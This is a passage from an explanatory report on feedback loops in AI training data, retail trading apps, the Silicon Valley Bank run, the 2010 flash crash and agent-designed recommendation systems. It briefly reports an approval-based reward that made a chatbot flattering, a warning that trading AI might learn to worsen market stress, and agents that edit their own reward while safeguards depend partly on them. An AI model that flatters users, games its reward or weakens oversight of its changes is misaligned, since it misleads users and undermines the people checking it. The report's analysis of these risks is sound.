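A developer could test this directly by training two models on equal amounts of web text, but excluding pages from mostly machine-written sites for one of them. The developer could then ask both models about rare subjects, and ask them the same open questions many times, to see whether the model trained on the AI-written pages knows less or gives less varied answers. Outsiders can't do this with commercial models because they don't know what text the models were trained on.

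### Filters and deliberate synthetic data

Filters for training text don't necessarily look for AI writing. The filter used for Dolma, an open collection of training text, drops lines that don't end in punctuation, then rejects pages with heavy repetition, too few common English words or too many bullet points, as He, Govindan and colleagues describe it. Fluent AI prose easily passes these checks. The researchers classified only sites with at least 15 pages that had survived this filter, and still judged 20.9% of those archived between January and July 2026 to be mostly machine-written, up from 2.0% in late 2022.

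A developer could add an AI detector, but the inexpensive one that He and colleagues used misses text from the newest models. They estimate that a commercial detector able to recognise it would cost more than 300 times as much. Detectors can also misclassify human writing. The DeGenTWeb system classed a site that hosts the Bible as machine-written, apparently because language models have learned the text so well that they can easily predict it. A filter based on such predictability could discard some of the most widely quoted human writing.

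Developers also have models write training text on purpose, partly because human text may run short. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the supply of high-quality public text will run out between 2026 and 2032. Unlike with a stray AI-written web page, the developer knows where this text came from and can check it before training on it. If a model writes 100 short programs and the developer keeps only those that run correctly, the test adds information that the model's raw output lacked. The bell curve example has no such check, because every point goes into the next fit.

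The result still depends on how the model's output is checked. OpenAI's reinforcement learning also trains a model on its own replies after scoring them. In the April 2025 update, a score based on users' approval probably contributed to the model's flattery.

Fresh human text may also become harder to fund. Kumari cites the Reuters Institute's finding that Google search traffic to more than 2,500 websites fell by 33% between November 2024 and November 2025. If people read AI answers instead of the pages behind them, publishers earn less from testing a gadget or sending a reporter, while rewriting someone else's review gets cheaper. The loop would then reduce the supply of new evidence that keeps it stable. The traffic figures don't show whether publishers have cut original work for this reason, or how much of the fall is due to AI answers.

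## Trading apps, social media and the run on Silicon Valley Bank

Feedback loops can run much faster in financial markets than in the training of language models, because every trade can change the price and everyone can see the new price immediately. Trading apps and financial websites also rank shares by how far their prices have moved, so people who buy from these rankings can move the prices that determine them.

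### Robinhood's list of top movers

Robinhood is an American broker whose app lets people buy shares without paying commission. By May 2020 it had 13 million users, about half of them first-time investors. Barber, Huang and colleagues (2021) studied the app's "Top Movers" list in *Attention-Induced Trading and Returns*. The list shows the 20 stocks whose prices have risen or fallen most, in percentage terms, since the previous day's close. It leaves out companies worth less than $300 million.

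Suppose a small bicycle maker reports good sales and its shares open 12% higher. The rise puts the company on the list, some users notice it and buy, and their orders push the price up by another 2%. The company then moves up the list, and more users see it. This reinforcing loop needs no retraining because the list depends only on prices and company size.

If the shares open 12% lower instead, the company also appears on the list. Users who buy push the price back up, so the same list creates a correcting loop for falling stocks. If the bad news is accurate, though, these buyers only delay the fall.

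The list also limits the feedback loop by measuring each move from the previous close. A rise on one day doesn't count the next, so the bicycle maker needs another large move to stay on the list.

### Separating the list from the news

A stock that jumps 12% is usually in the news, so users might have bought it even if it hadn't been on the list. Barber and colleagues used the $300 million minimum to separate the effect of the list from the effect of the news. Companies worth $290 million and $310 million should attract similar attention after similar price moves, but only the larger one can appear on the list.

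Barber and colleagues compared companies within $50 million of the cutoff whose prices had moved by similar amounts overnight. In their simplest calculation, companies just above the cutoff gained about 96 more Robinhood holders during the day than those just below it. Other versions gave estimates from 49 to 247, most of them statistically significant. They found no such jump at $250 million, where the list has no cutoff. They did not have copies of the list and had to infer which stocks were on it from price changes, but the results are still good evidence that the display caused people to buy.

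A second check is that Robinhood mixes the day's big winners and losers, while most financial websites list them separately. Retail investors in general bought the winners much more heavily than the losers, but Robinhood's users bought both about equally. This evidence is weaker, because Robinhood may attract more people who like to buy after a fall.

Robinhood users' buying was also unusually concentrated. On an average day, ten stocks accounted for 35% of it, compared with 24% for retail investors as a whole. When the app failed for a full day in March 2020, the retail share of trading fell 6% below its usual level across all stocks, but 28% below it in the 50 stocks attracting the most attention.

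### How prices fell back

Barber and colleagues defined herding episodes as the largest daily percentage increases in the number of users holding a stock. They found 4,884 episodes between May 2018 and August 2020, about nine a day. The stocks rose by an average of 14% on the day of the episode. Over the next 20 trading days they trailed the market by 4.7%, with most of that gap opening in the first week. After the 45 most extreme episodes, in which the number of holders grew at least 8.5-fold in a day, the stocks trailed by 19.6%.

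Stocks that jump often fall back a little, regardless of who buys them. Allowing for this only reduced the five-day loss from 2.9% to 2.6%. Prices also fell after herding into stocks that had opened lower, which fits the idea that buyers were delaying a justified fall.

The losses were limited to small companies. Stocks of companies worth more than $1 billion showed no clear pattern, and among shares priced above $5 the five-day loss was less than 1%. One would expect this if the buying moved prices, since a few thousand small orders have little effect on a large company's share price.

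The list can't explain all of the herding. A quarter of the herding episodes with known company values involved companies worth less than $45 million, far too small to appear on it. Users also exchanged tips on forums such as Reddit, and in 73% of the episodes, retail investors in general were herding too. The cutoff test shows that the list affected buying, and the later losses suggest that concentrated buying affected prices. Barber and colleagues did not test whether prices rose more just above the cutoff than just below it, which would have helped show whether the list itself affected prices.

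Their figures suggest a loop gain well below one from day to day. Herding into a stock raised the chance of herding into it again the next day by about ten percentage points, and being among the 20 biggest movers added another five. If each episode set off 0.15 more, a chain would average about 1.2 episodes. The estimate is rough because it ignores the size of episodes and misses any loop within a single day. But the evidence for a loop within a day is also weak, since much of the average rise had happened by the time the market opened, and the median stock closed about where it had opened.

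Short sellers, who borrow shares and sell them in the hope of buying them back for less, helped to correct the prices. Short selling was far higher in stocks that Robinhood's users were crowding into than in other stocks with similar price changes. Until August 2020, Robinhood published how many users held each stock, which made the crowding easy to see. The published data probably strengthened the correcting loop, at the users' expense. Over an average episode, users earned about 5.5% less than they would have by trading a fund that tracks the market.

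This kind of correction needs someone willing to trade against the crowd. Scharnowski (2026), in *Social media high‐frequency trading and market making after‐hours*, reports that the decline in market quality is much stronger and faster outside regular trading hours. Fewer people trade then, and the firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell can choose not to.

### Why Silicon Valley Bank was vulnerable

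When a share price rises too far, someone can profit by selling, but a bank run has no similar check. Suppose a bank owes its depositors $100 million but could raise only $90 million by selling everything today. A depositor can safely stay if nobody else withdraws, but if everyone does, the last $10 million goes unpaid, so each depositor wants to withdraw before the others. The same bank can therefore survive or fail depending on what its depositors expect each other to do. Economists have modelled runs this way since a 1983 paper by Diamond and Dybvig.

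Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), a Californian bank for technology start-ups, was unusually exposed to this danger. The US government insures deposits of up to $250,000, but start-ups kept much larger sums there. According to the Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*, part of its review of the failure, about 94% of SVB's deposits were uninsured, compared with 41% at other large banks. SVB had put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. As rates rose, it removed hedges, contracts that would have offset some of the loss.

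On 8 March 2023, SVB announced that it had lost $1.8 billion on a sale of bonds and wanted to raise $2.25 billion from investors. Depositors took this as a sign of distress and withdrew over $40 billion the next day. The bank expected requests for more than $100 billion on 10 March, but California's regulator closed it that morning.

In the letter introducing its review, the Federal Reserve (2023) called the failure "a textbook case of mismanagement" and also blamed its own supervisors. This admission makes its account more believable, because a regulator under criticism has some reason to blame social media instead. The Federal Reserve did write that social media appears to have fuelled the run, together with a close network of investors and technology firms that withdrew their deposits in a coordinated way.

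In *Rushing to Judgment and the Banking Crisis of 2023*, Kelly and Rose (2025) put withdrawal requests on the first day of the run at $42 billion and collected figures for two banks that faced runs next.

| Date in March 2023 | Bank | Withdrawals | Share of deposits before its run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | SVB | $42 billion | 25% |
| 10 | SVB (expected) | Over $100 billion | Over 60% |
| 10 | Signature | $18.6 billion | 20% |
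| 10 | First Republic | $25 billion | 14% |
| 13 | First Republic | $40 billion | 23% |

SVB's withdrawals were therefore on course to grow at least 2.4-fold in a day, which looks like a loop gain above one, though part of that growth could have come from depositors who heard the bank's announcement a day late and would have left regardless of what others did. The growth also had a limit, since only $123 billion was left to withdraw.

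### What Twitter added

During a run, people tweet about whichever bank is in trouble, so tweets and losses would rise together even if the tweets had no effect. *Social Media as a Bank Run Catalyst* (Cookson, Fox and colleagues, 2023) therefore compares banks by how much people had discussed them on Twitter before the run. It relies mainly on share prices because hourly or daily withdrawal data were not readily available.

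Banks with high exposure to Twitter before the run lost 4.3 percentage points more of their stock market value during it. Exposure mattered more at banks with the classic weaknesses, where it also predicted larger deposit outflows over the quarter. During the run, heavy Twitter attention to a bank over the previous four hours predicted further falls in its share price.

These results come from a version revised in August 2025. In a June 2023 draft, Cookson and colleagues estimated a difference of 6.6 points and reported that negative tweets led to immediate losses. In the revision, they find no sign that negative sentiment made runs worse. The amount of attention mattered instead, particularly when people retweeted posts widely. The estimate shrank by a third between versions, which calls for some caution, though the basic finding remained.

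Banks that people often discuss on Twitter may also have customers who know one another and would have talked anyway. Cookson and colleagues report that other characteristics of the banks don't explain their results, but it is hard to measure which customers know one another. They also studied how much people posted and shared, not what Twitter's ranking model showed them, so their results can't establish whether a chronological feed would have slowed the run.

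### Private messages and large depositors

Kelly and Rose think social media and banking apps explain little of the speed of the withdrawals. The money belonged mostly to companies, whose finance staff have been able to wire large sums for decades. Banking apps usually limit withdrawals to four or five figures a day, whereas the average withdrawal from Signature on 10 March was $11.6 million. A depositor trying to withdraw before others do also has little reason to tell the public.

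Bloomberg found that warnings about Silicon Valley Bank had circulated on WhatsApp, by email and by text well before they reached Twitter. According to Cookson and Schiller, Twitter posts using the bank's stock ticker surged at around 9 a.m. Eastern time on 9 March, about 17 hours after the bank's announcement. General posts about the bank followed roughly two and a half hours later. By then, many large depositors had probably already heard the warnings.

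Kelly and Rose also point to runs on five cryptocurrency firms in 2022. Customers could withdraw through an app and discussed the firms constantly on Twitter, yet the runs lasted ten days on average and took about 21% of funds. Easy withdrawals and public discussion were evidently not enough to produce a run as fast as SVB's.

They prefer the explanation that depositors had lost faith in banks built around start-ups and cryptocurrency. Silvergate, a bank for cryptocurrency firms, had announced its closure within half an hour of SVB's announcement. This loss of faith helps explain which banks suffered. The six worst-affected banks all had start-up or cryptocurrency customers, and their share prices fell by more than 60%, while those of 69 other midsize and large banks fell by about 40% or less. The 4.3-point difference for Twitter exposure is modest compared with those falls.

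But loss of faith doesn't fully explain the speed of the run. Kelly and Rose note that the 1984 run on Continental Illinois lasted more than a week even though depositors mostly used automated wires. Their comparison suggests that faster transfers were not the main change, though faster communication could have been. A WhatsApp group of investors can spread alarm within minutes, as Twitter can. Most likely, private messages started the run at SVB and Twitter spread the alarm to other depositors and other banks.

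Regulators could test this by matching the times of widely shared tweets to their records of individual wire transfers, which other researchers have used to show that ordinary households hardly took part in the run. The comparison would show whether withdrawals accelerated after the tweets or had already peaked.

### Slow supervision and a fast run

In 2020, 2021 and 2022, supervisors found weaknesses in how SVB managed interest-rate risk. According to the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways*, they did not issue a formal finding until November 2022, and the bank failed before they could finalise a lower rating. Meanwhile, SVB changed the assumptions behind its own risk measures, which made the risks look smaller without fixing them. The weakness therefore went uncorrected for at least two years before a run that took less than two days.

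*Social Media Monitoring to Predict Bank Runs* (2026) analysed 160,000 tweets and found that their tone became significantly more negative before the runs on both Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank. A warning based on tone would be useful only if it rarely flagged banks that were in no danger. Even a reliable warning on the morning of 9 March would have given regulators about a day, too little time to repair a bank's balance sheet.

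Closing SVB stopped the withdrawals there but not elsewhere. On Sunday 12 March, the government guaranteed all deposits at SVB and Signature, and the Federal Reserve offered banks loans against the full face value of their government bonds. First Republic's depositors had no such guarantee and withdrew another $40 billion on Monday. The outflow slowed after 11 large banks deposited $30 billion there on Thursday. In late April, First Republic reported larger deposit losses than investors had expected, which set off a second wave of withdrawals. Regulators seized the bank on 1 May.

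## The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by 5% to 6% in a few minutes and recovered most of the loss within half an hour. The main official account is *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, by staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets.

The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Investors use it to bet on the whole market or to protect themselves against a fall without selling their shares. One contract was then worth about $55,000.

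Prices had been falling all day on news about Greece's debts. According to the joint report, the buy orders waiting in the E-mini market had shrunk from nearly $6 billion early that morning to $2.65 billion by 2:30 p.m. Eastern time. Two minutes later, a mutual fund company, which officials identified to the press as Waddell & Reed, began selling 75,000 contracts worth $4.1 billion to hedge its stock holdings.

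The company used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded over the previous minute, whatever the price. In an earlier sale of this size, it had combined manual trading with programs that took account of price and time, and had taken more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts. This time the sale took about 20 minutes.

| Eastern time | Events in the E-mini market |
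|---|---|
| 2:32 | The selling program starts |
| 2:41–2:44 | The price falls by about 3% |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | The price falls by another 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange pauses trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price soon starts to rise |
| About 2:51 | The selling program finishes |
| 3:08 | The price is nearly back to its level before the drop |

Some widely quoted figures exaggerate what happened in those minutes. The program had sold only about 35,000 of its 75,000 contracts when the price reached its low. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) says that the Dow Jones index lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes. This seems to include the decline earlier in the day, because the paper also gives a low of 9% to 10% below the opening level and a sudden fall of only 5% to 6%, or roughly 600 points.

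### Why volume misled the program

The program used volume, the number of contracts traded, as a proxy for how much selling the market could absorb. This often works, because a busy market usually has many buyers. But volume also includes sales between traders who don't intend to keep what they buy.

Suppose a fund sells 100 contracts to a trader who immediately resells them, and so on until they have changed hands ten times. Volume is now 1,000, but the same 100 contracts still need a buyer who will hold them. A program that sells 9% of volume responds by selling 90 more.

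On 6 May, high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade rapidly and hold little for long, first bought some of the fund's contracts, then sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44. In the last 15 seconds before the pause, they traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49% of all trading, but increased their holdings by only about 200. Unfilled buy orders had meanwhile fallen to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level. Volume was therefore rising while the market was losing its ability to absorb sales.

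*Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (Marron, 2010) describes a reinforcing loop in which the program's selling raised volume and the higher volume made it sell faster. By itself, that loop is weak, because each contract the program sells adds one to volume, which leads it to sell only 0.09 more. The loop gain reaches one only if each sale leads to about 11 contracts of trading within a minute. If a contract changes hands ten times, as in the example, the gain is 0.9. Rapid trading among high-frequency traders could have pushed the gain higher, but it is hard to know how much of that trading the program set off.

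The feedback loop through trading volume was also too slow to explain the final plunge. Duffy (2010), testifying to the US Senate for the exchange company CME, described a fall of 12.75 index points, more than 1%, in about half a second. Several traders together had sold only 1,100 contracts. A program that works from the previous minute's volume can hardly speed up much in that time.

Stop orders, which are standing instructions to sell once the price falls to a set level, can create a faster loop. Each sale lowers the price and can trigger the next stop order. When few buy orders are left, even a small sale can start a cascade.

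### Five seconds without trades

*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, describes a CME safeguard that paused trading when stop orders would have pushed the price outside a set range, which was six index points for the E-mini. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange did not carry any out. It then set a new price through an auction, as it did at the start of each day.

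The five-second pause lasted about ten times as long as the final plunge. Without trades, there were no new prices to trigger stop orders, and buy orders had time to accumulate. The auction also gave buyers a common price, so they were less likely to buy just before another drop.

The pause apparently worked by bringing buyers back, since prices rose rapidly afterward even though the selling program sped up. The program sold its remaining 40,000 contracts in under six minutes, or roughly 7,000 a minute, compared with 2,600 a minute before the pause.

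Aldrich and colleagues doubt that the pause alone caused the recovery. They found growing delays in the published trades of SPY, a fund that tracks the same index, so traders saw increasingly old prices. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the data feed began to label late trades as delayed, and the recovery started immediately afterwards. Traders may have returned because they could trust the data again. Aldrich and colleagues call this explanation preliminary, and the pause may have helped the data catch up.

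### Shares for one cent

Many individual shares kept falling after the E-mini had started to recover. The firms that normally stand ready to buy had set their own systems to stop trading when prices moved too far. Staff then had to check whether the prices were errors, how much risk the firm carried and whether exchanges might later cancel its trades. Some firms returned on less generous terms, and a significant number withdrew completely.

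Sellers kept placing orders, which reached "stub quotes", placeholder prices far from the market that firms posted only because they had to quote something. Accenture's shares fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49, then returned to $39.51 by 2:50. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level. After the market closed, the exchanges agreed to cancel these trades.

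The firms' private pauses probably made the crash worse because they removed buyers while sellers carried on, whereas CME's pause stopped both at once. Each firm that stopped trading also left a thinner market, which gave the next firm another reason to stop.

### Who caused the crash?

Kirilenko and colleagues used confidential records of every E-mini trade, including account numbers, to find out how different traders behaved. They sorted over 15,000 accounts into groups and classed 16 of the most active as high-frequency traders, based on their trading over the previous three days. Together these 16 accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and the total stayed below 6,000 even with slower market makers included. But long-term investors were selling about 30,000 more contracts than other long-term investors were buying, so the high-frequency traders and market makers could not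 have absorbed the difference without holding far more than they normally did.

Kirilenko and colleagues also found no significant change in how the high-frequency traders' holdings moved with prices during the fall. These traders may still have made it worse. On the days before the crash, they made 55% of the sales that used up the last buy orders before the price dropped a step, compared with 34% of all sales to existing buy orders. In a normal market, other buyers soon replace those orders. On 6 May few did, so the same behaviour could push the price further down. In an early draft of the study, Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2010) concluded that high-frequency traders did not start the crash but made it worse.

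CME objected to the attention given to the mutual fund. In a reply reproduced by Misunderstood Finance (2010), it noted that 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of that day's volume and less than 9% of the volume while the program ran. Like the program, this defence relies on trading volume, which is a misleading measure of the sale's relative size. The sale was worth $4.1 billion, while the buy orders waiting at 2:30 totalled only $2.65 billion.

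Menkveld and Yueshen, in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, emphasise the links between exchanges. Arbitrageurs normally buy where a price is low and sell where it is high, so someone selling E-minis in Chicago indirectly reaches buyers of shares in New York. If arbitrageurs withdraw, the seller has to rely on local buyers. INSEAD Knowledge reports that prices on different exchanges moved apart just before the crash, and that the shares whose prices diverged first were the first to crash. This timing is consistent with the explanation, but the price gaps could have been an early symptom of the crash rather than its cause.

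Five years after the crash, the CFTC (2015) accused Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader based in London, of contributing to it by spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders with the intention of cancelling them. Aldrich and colleagues found an unusual build-up of sell orders on the afternoon of the crash, but these orders were far from the current price. They also found that such orders had almost no relationship with later price movements, and they consider it highly unlikely that Sarao caused the crash.

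In 2016 a court ordered Sarao to pay more than $38 million. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), he admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance of orders and creating artificial prices on the day of the crash. This is a weaker admission than saying he caused the crash, and a defendant who settles has little reason to dispute the regulator's wording. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reports that a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention after he helped the government identify other cheats.

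The case that Sarao was the main cause of the crash is weak. Aldrich and colleagues produced a similar crash in a simulation from a large sell order and the market conditions at the time. This shows that his orders weren't necessary for a crash, though they may have contributed to this one.

### Price limits and halts since 2010

American regulators introduced market-wide circuit breakers after the October 1987 crash. These rules halt all share trading after a large fall, but *Intraday Rallies and Crashes* notes that they failed to stop the sharp falls in individual shares on 6 May. The SEC responded by introducing trading pauses for individual shares.

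Price bands began to replace those pauses in 2013. Shares in most large companies generally can't trade more than 5% above or below their average price over the previous five minutes. If a share's price stays at the limit for 15 seconds, the exchange halts trading in it for five minutes. Such a band would have prevented Accenture's one-cent trades. The market-wide rules also changed, so that a 7% or 13% fall in the S&P 500 now halts trading for 15 minutes and a 20% fall closes the market for the day.

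Halts could also make a fall worse if people rush to sell before trading stops, which economists call the magnet effect. Marginal Revolution's *Are “circuit breakers” overrated?* (2023) describes a model in which prices swing more violently as they approach the limit, making a halt more likely. In the model, a circuit breaker can leave investors better or worse off.

In January 2016, China began halting trading for 15 minutes after a 5% move in its main index and closing the market for the day after a 7% move. On the first trading day, the index reached the first limit at 1:12 p.m. and the second at 1:33, about six minutes after trading resumed. Regulators suspended the rule that week. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers* found signs of the effect in both the index and individual shares. The small gap between the limits probably contributed, since anyone who still wanted to sell after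 the first halt had good reason to hurry.

Other evidence goes against a magnet effect. *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers* (Clapham, 2018) found that trading slowed and volatility fell as prices approached the limit, whether or not the exchange disclosed the limit. Global Trading reports that the World Federation of Exchanges, an industry group, found no magnet effect in market-wide halts either. But firms were more reluctant to offer trades after a market-wide halt than after a halt in a single share.

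Dong, Chen and colleagues, in *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits*, studied nine halts in six countries in March 2020. Price movements accelerated before the limit, as the magnet effect predicts, but trading volume usually fell, which doesn't look like a rush to sell. Studies of this kind also have a selection problem, because they examine days when the price reached the limit, and an accelerating fall is more likely to reach it even if nobody is thinking about a halt. A better comparison would use similar falls in markets with different limits.

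### AI traders that act alike

The mutual fund's program followed a fixed rule. Regulators now also worry about systems that learn from data and may develop similar strategies. In *Artificial intelligence in the financial system* (2025), the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that such systems could lead firms to hold similar positions and react the same way during a crisis. The committee also said that a system might learn to profit from market stress and act to make such stress more likely.

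The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, is also concerned about similar behaviour. Its October 2025 report, *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector*, found that authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring how financial firms use AI.

Experiments with language models are less alarming so far. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, gave language models a trading task previously used to study herding in people. The models relied more on private information and followed the crowd less than people did. They could still be induced to herd when they were instructed to maximise profit and following others was the best strategy.

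This result may not apply to real markets. The task gives each trader separate information, whereas many funds using the same model might read the same news and make the same mistake. They could then all sell at the same moment without copying one another. Lopez-Lira (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, built a simulated stock market in which language models followed their assigned strategies closely and prices sometimes formed bubbles. He warns that similar instructions could make many models trade alike.

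No published investigation appears to have traced a crash to AI traders that learned similar strategies. Traders can act alike without having learned similar strategies. INSEAD Knowledge describes a flash crash in 2013 after hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely report explosions at the White House. Investigators would struggle to identify AI as the cause of a crash. The records that Kirilenko and colleagues used show which account made each trade, but not which model, if any, made the decision. Two funds that sell in the same second may share a model or may have seen the same headline.

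## Software agents that redesign YouTube's ranking model

Software agents now write parts of YouTube's ranking model. Wang and colleagues, who work at Google, describe a system in which the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro does much of an engineer's job. It proposes a change, writes the code, trains the changed model and tests it on users.

This goes further than ordinary retraining, because the agents can change how the model learns and what it tries to achieve.

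### Two agents and a shared journal

One agent produces candidate models, starting a new run each day. Every five minutes, it proposes changes, starts training jobs or analyses the latest day's viewing records. A typical proposal changes about ten of the roughly one thousand lines in a model definition. A full cycle of the loop takes much longer than five minutes, because training a candidate takes hours and users' satisfaction becomes visible only after days or weeks.

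Once a day, a second agent ranks the candidates, trains the most promising ones, gives them a share of live traffic and collects the results. It also stops testing candidates that have fallen in its ranking. Both agents read a shared journal of earlier configurations and their scores, so the reactions of real users influence the next proposals. Agents that had to improve the training method without this history did clearly worse.

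The agents edit the system's optimiser, architecture and reward. The optimiser adjusts the model's parameters during training. The architecture is the structure of the neural network. The reward is a formula that scores what users do, so it defines what the ranking model learns to maximise.

The agents compare candidate optimisers and architectures by their training loss. They can't compare rewards this way, because a model that predicts only clicks will have a lower loss than one that also predicts satisfaction, which is harder. For rewards, they instead use measures such as how well a model's predictions match the videos people watch for a long time.

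Reward changes matter most for the feedback loop because they alter which behaviour it reinforces. In one case, an agent multiplied the existing reward formula by a new factor for whether the user is actively engaging with content. Wang and colleagues don't specify which actions count as active engagement. If commenting does, a video that starts arguments in its comments would rise in the ranking, and its maker would have a reason to start more.

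### Small gains from many experiments

Wang and colleagues tested each change on the page where people watch a video. They measured its effect with one metric for that page and another for all of YouTube, but don't name either metric. The table shows four of the changes, all with statistically significant gains.

| Change | Across YouTube | On the watch page |
|---|---|---|
| New optimiser | +0.06% | +0.12% |
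| New architecture | +0.06% | +0.14% |
| New reward formula | +0.05% | +0.17% |
| Different settings for the reward | +0.05% | +0.21% |

Small gains are normal for a system that engineers have improved for years. If the first metric were watch time, a gain of 0.05% would add less than two seconds to an hour of viewing, but a hundred such gains would add up to about 5%. On average, the agents' changes did better than 64% of recent human-designed launches on the YouTube-wide metric and 73% on the watch-page metric.

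The agents run about 100 experiments a week, while engineers working by hand run between one and ten. In two weeks, the agents found reward settings that improved both metrics, after engineers had tried for several months without success. The language model cost about $20,000 over six months. People still supply the initial research idea and review the metrics at the end.

Running so many experiments also produces more lucky results. If 100 useless changes went through live tests, two or three would probably look significantly better by chance. Luck is unlikely to explain the reward gains on the watch page, which are at least two and a half times their margin of error. The YouTube-wide reward gains are only about one and a half times their margin of error. Wang and colleagues don't report repeating the tests on new users.

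### Routine tuning and limits on change

Other evidence suggests that such agents are better at tuning than at inventing. *AutoRSE* (Tian, Fang et al., 2026) tested seven combinations of language model and agent software on six recommendation tasks. Each agent had 12 hours on one graphics processor to improve a published model.

The average improvement was 16.1%, but this can't be compared with YouTube's 0.05%. The 16.1% figure measures accuracy on stored data, with no live users, and some of the starting models had far more room to improve. On one task, five of the seven combinations made the model worse.

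The agents ran 4,425 experiments, of which 91.7% were engineering refinements, mostly combining several models' predictions or adjusting numerical settings. Only 1.0% changed the training objective, the closest equivalent to YouTube's reward.

Tian and colleagues also gave one agent a library of ideas from research papers and competitions. It scored 13.35% higher on average than when it brainstormed its own ideas. At YouTube, a person supplies the idea, so that person may contribute more than it seems. However, the comparison used only DeepSeek V4 Flash, and a stronger language model might have better ideas.

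These findings are compatible with Google's, because Google assigned agents specifically to the reward, whereas Tian and colleagues let them choose what to change. Google's agents also tended to make tiny adjustments, such as raising a learning rate from 0.1 to 0.11, until they were instructed to innovate. Neither study shows runaway self-improvement. In *AutoRSE*, the agents made most of their gains in the first six hours, and then progress levelled off.

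A company can also restrict what agents may change. *SR-Agent* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for Kuaishou's online shop that adjusts only the rules applied after ranking, such as limits on similar products, and leaves the ranking model unchanged. In one case, an agent that inspects pages from a shopper's point of view found three nearly identical handheld massagers. The existing rule had missed them because the catalogue listed them in three different categories.

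A second agent diagnoses the cause of such problems, and the system can then make four kinds of change, each within fixed limits. For example, a single update can move a similarity threshold by at most 0.15. Separate software rejects any change outside these limits. A change must then fix the original problem, cause no new ones in a replay of past traffic, pass a human review and succeed in a live A/B test.

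YouTube's safeguards depend more on the agents. The published prompt tells the second agent to keep certain metrics within limits, and engineers do their final review after some users have already received the new version.

Even with its restrictions, Kuaishou completes a round of changes in three to five days instead of two to three weeks. Orders rose by 0.71% in a one-month A/B test, though Yang and colleagues give no margin of error. The company can trace and reverse each change, but the published limits apply to single updates, so several in the same direction could still add up to a large change. Auditing the software also doesn't show how shoppers and sellers will respond to it.

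### What an A/B test leaves out

Anything that affects both groups in an A/B test equally cancels out. This usefully removes the influence of a holiday or a big news story, but it also hides any effect that the new version itself has on both groups equally.

Suppose engineers give a new reward to 1% of users for two weeks while everyone else keeps the old one. The 1% watch 0.20% more. But after a full launch, later models trained on the new reward's logs would be worse, creators would pad their videos to suit it, and some viewers would lose interest after a few months. The table uses invented numbers and assumes that 1% of users cause 1% of the full effect on training data and creators.

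| Cause of change in watch time | New version in test | Old version in test | Measured difference | After full launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | +0.200% | 0 | +0.200% | +0.20% |
| Pooled training data | −0.001% | −0.001% | 0 | −0.10% |
| Creators' response | −0.003% | −0.003% | 0 | −0.30% |
| Later loss of interest | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.05% |
| Total | +0.196% | −0.004% | +0.200% | −0.25% |

The test shows a 0.2% gain for a change that will eventually reduce watch time by 0.25%. Adding more users to both groups would make the measurement more precise but would not correct its bias. Running the test for a year would reveal the later loss of interest, but not the effects through the data and the creators, because both groups share them.

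The hidden effects could also be good. If creators responded to a better reward by making better videos, the test would understate its benefit.

Wang and colleagues don't say how long their A/B tests ran or whether the two versions trained on separate data, so outsiders can't tell which of these effects the tests could have detected. *EvoRec* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system at Alibaba that aims for "human-free operation". In a seven-day test on a Southeast Asian shopping platform, the resulting model raised advertising revenue by 1.85% and the click rate by 1.02%. A week is probably too short to learn whether shoppers tire of the advertisements or sellers change what they offer.

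Automated design could make hidden effects accumulate faster. Suppose agents launch 20 changes a year, each with a measured gain of 0.05% and a hidden loss of 0.03%. The test results add up to a gain of 1%, but the real gain is 0.4%. The journal would contain 20 successes, and the agents would look for more changes like them. Human teams that rely on the same tests have the same problem, but they launch fewer changes.

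An A/B test can also miss harm to users when it measures the same kind of approval that the reward encourages, as happened in OpenAI's tests of the GPT-4o update.

### How pooled data can favour the worse version

*Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* proves that pooling data can even make the worse version win. This can happen when one version explores and the other always chooses what looks best so far. The second version learns from the first one's exploration without hurting its own results by exploring.

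Suppose watch time starts at 100. Exploration lowers a version's watch time by one point, but the resulting data raise the watch time of any version that trains on them by five points.

| Training data | Version that explores | Version that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Separate | 104 | 100 |
| Pooled | 104 | 105 |

With pooled data, the version that doesn't explore does better in the test. If the company then gives that version to everyone, exploration stops and watch time falls to 100.

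The proof covers simplified systems that choose repeatedly from a fixed set of options. When a version that never explores runs alone, it can get stuck on a poor option, so its expected losses keep growing. Those losses stop growing when it shares data with a version that explores. The paper also finds that pooling data does not reverse the result when the worse version's flaw is that it explores too much.

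Companies often move users to a new version gradually to limit risk, and the paper shows how this can reveal a wrong result. Suppose the share of users with the non-exploring version rises from 50% to 90%, and the benefit of the exploration data falls from five points to two. The non-exploring version still leads by 102 to 101, but average watch time across all users drops from 104.5 to 101.9. If that version were better, the average should have risen. On a real platform, engineers would have to allow for seasonal changes in viewing, because the check compares different periods.

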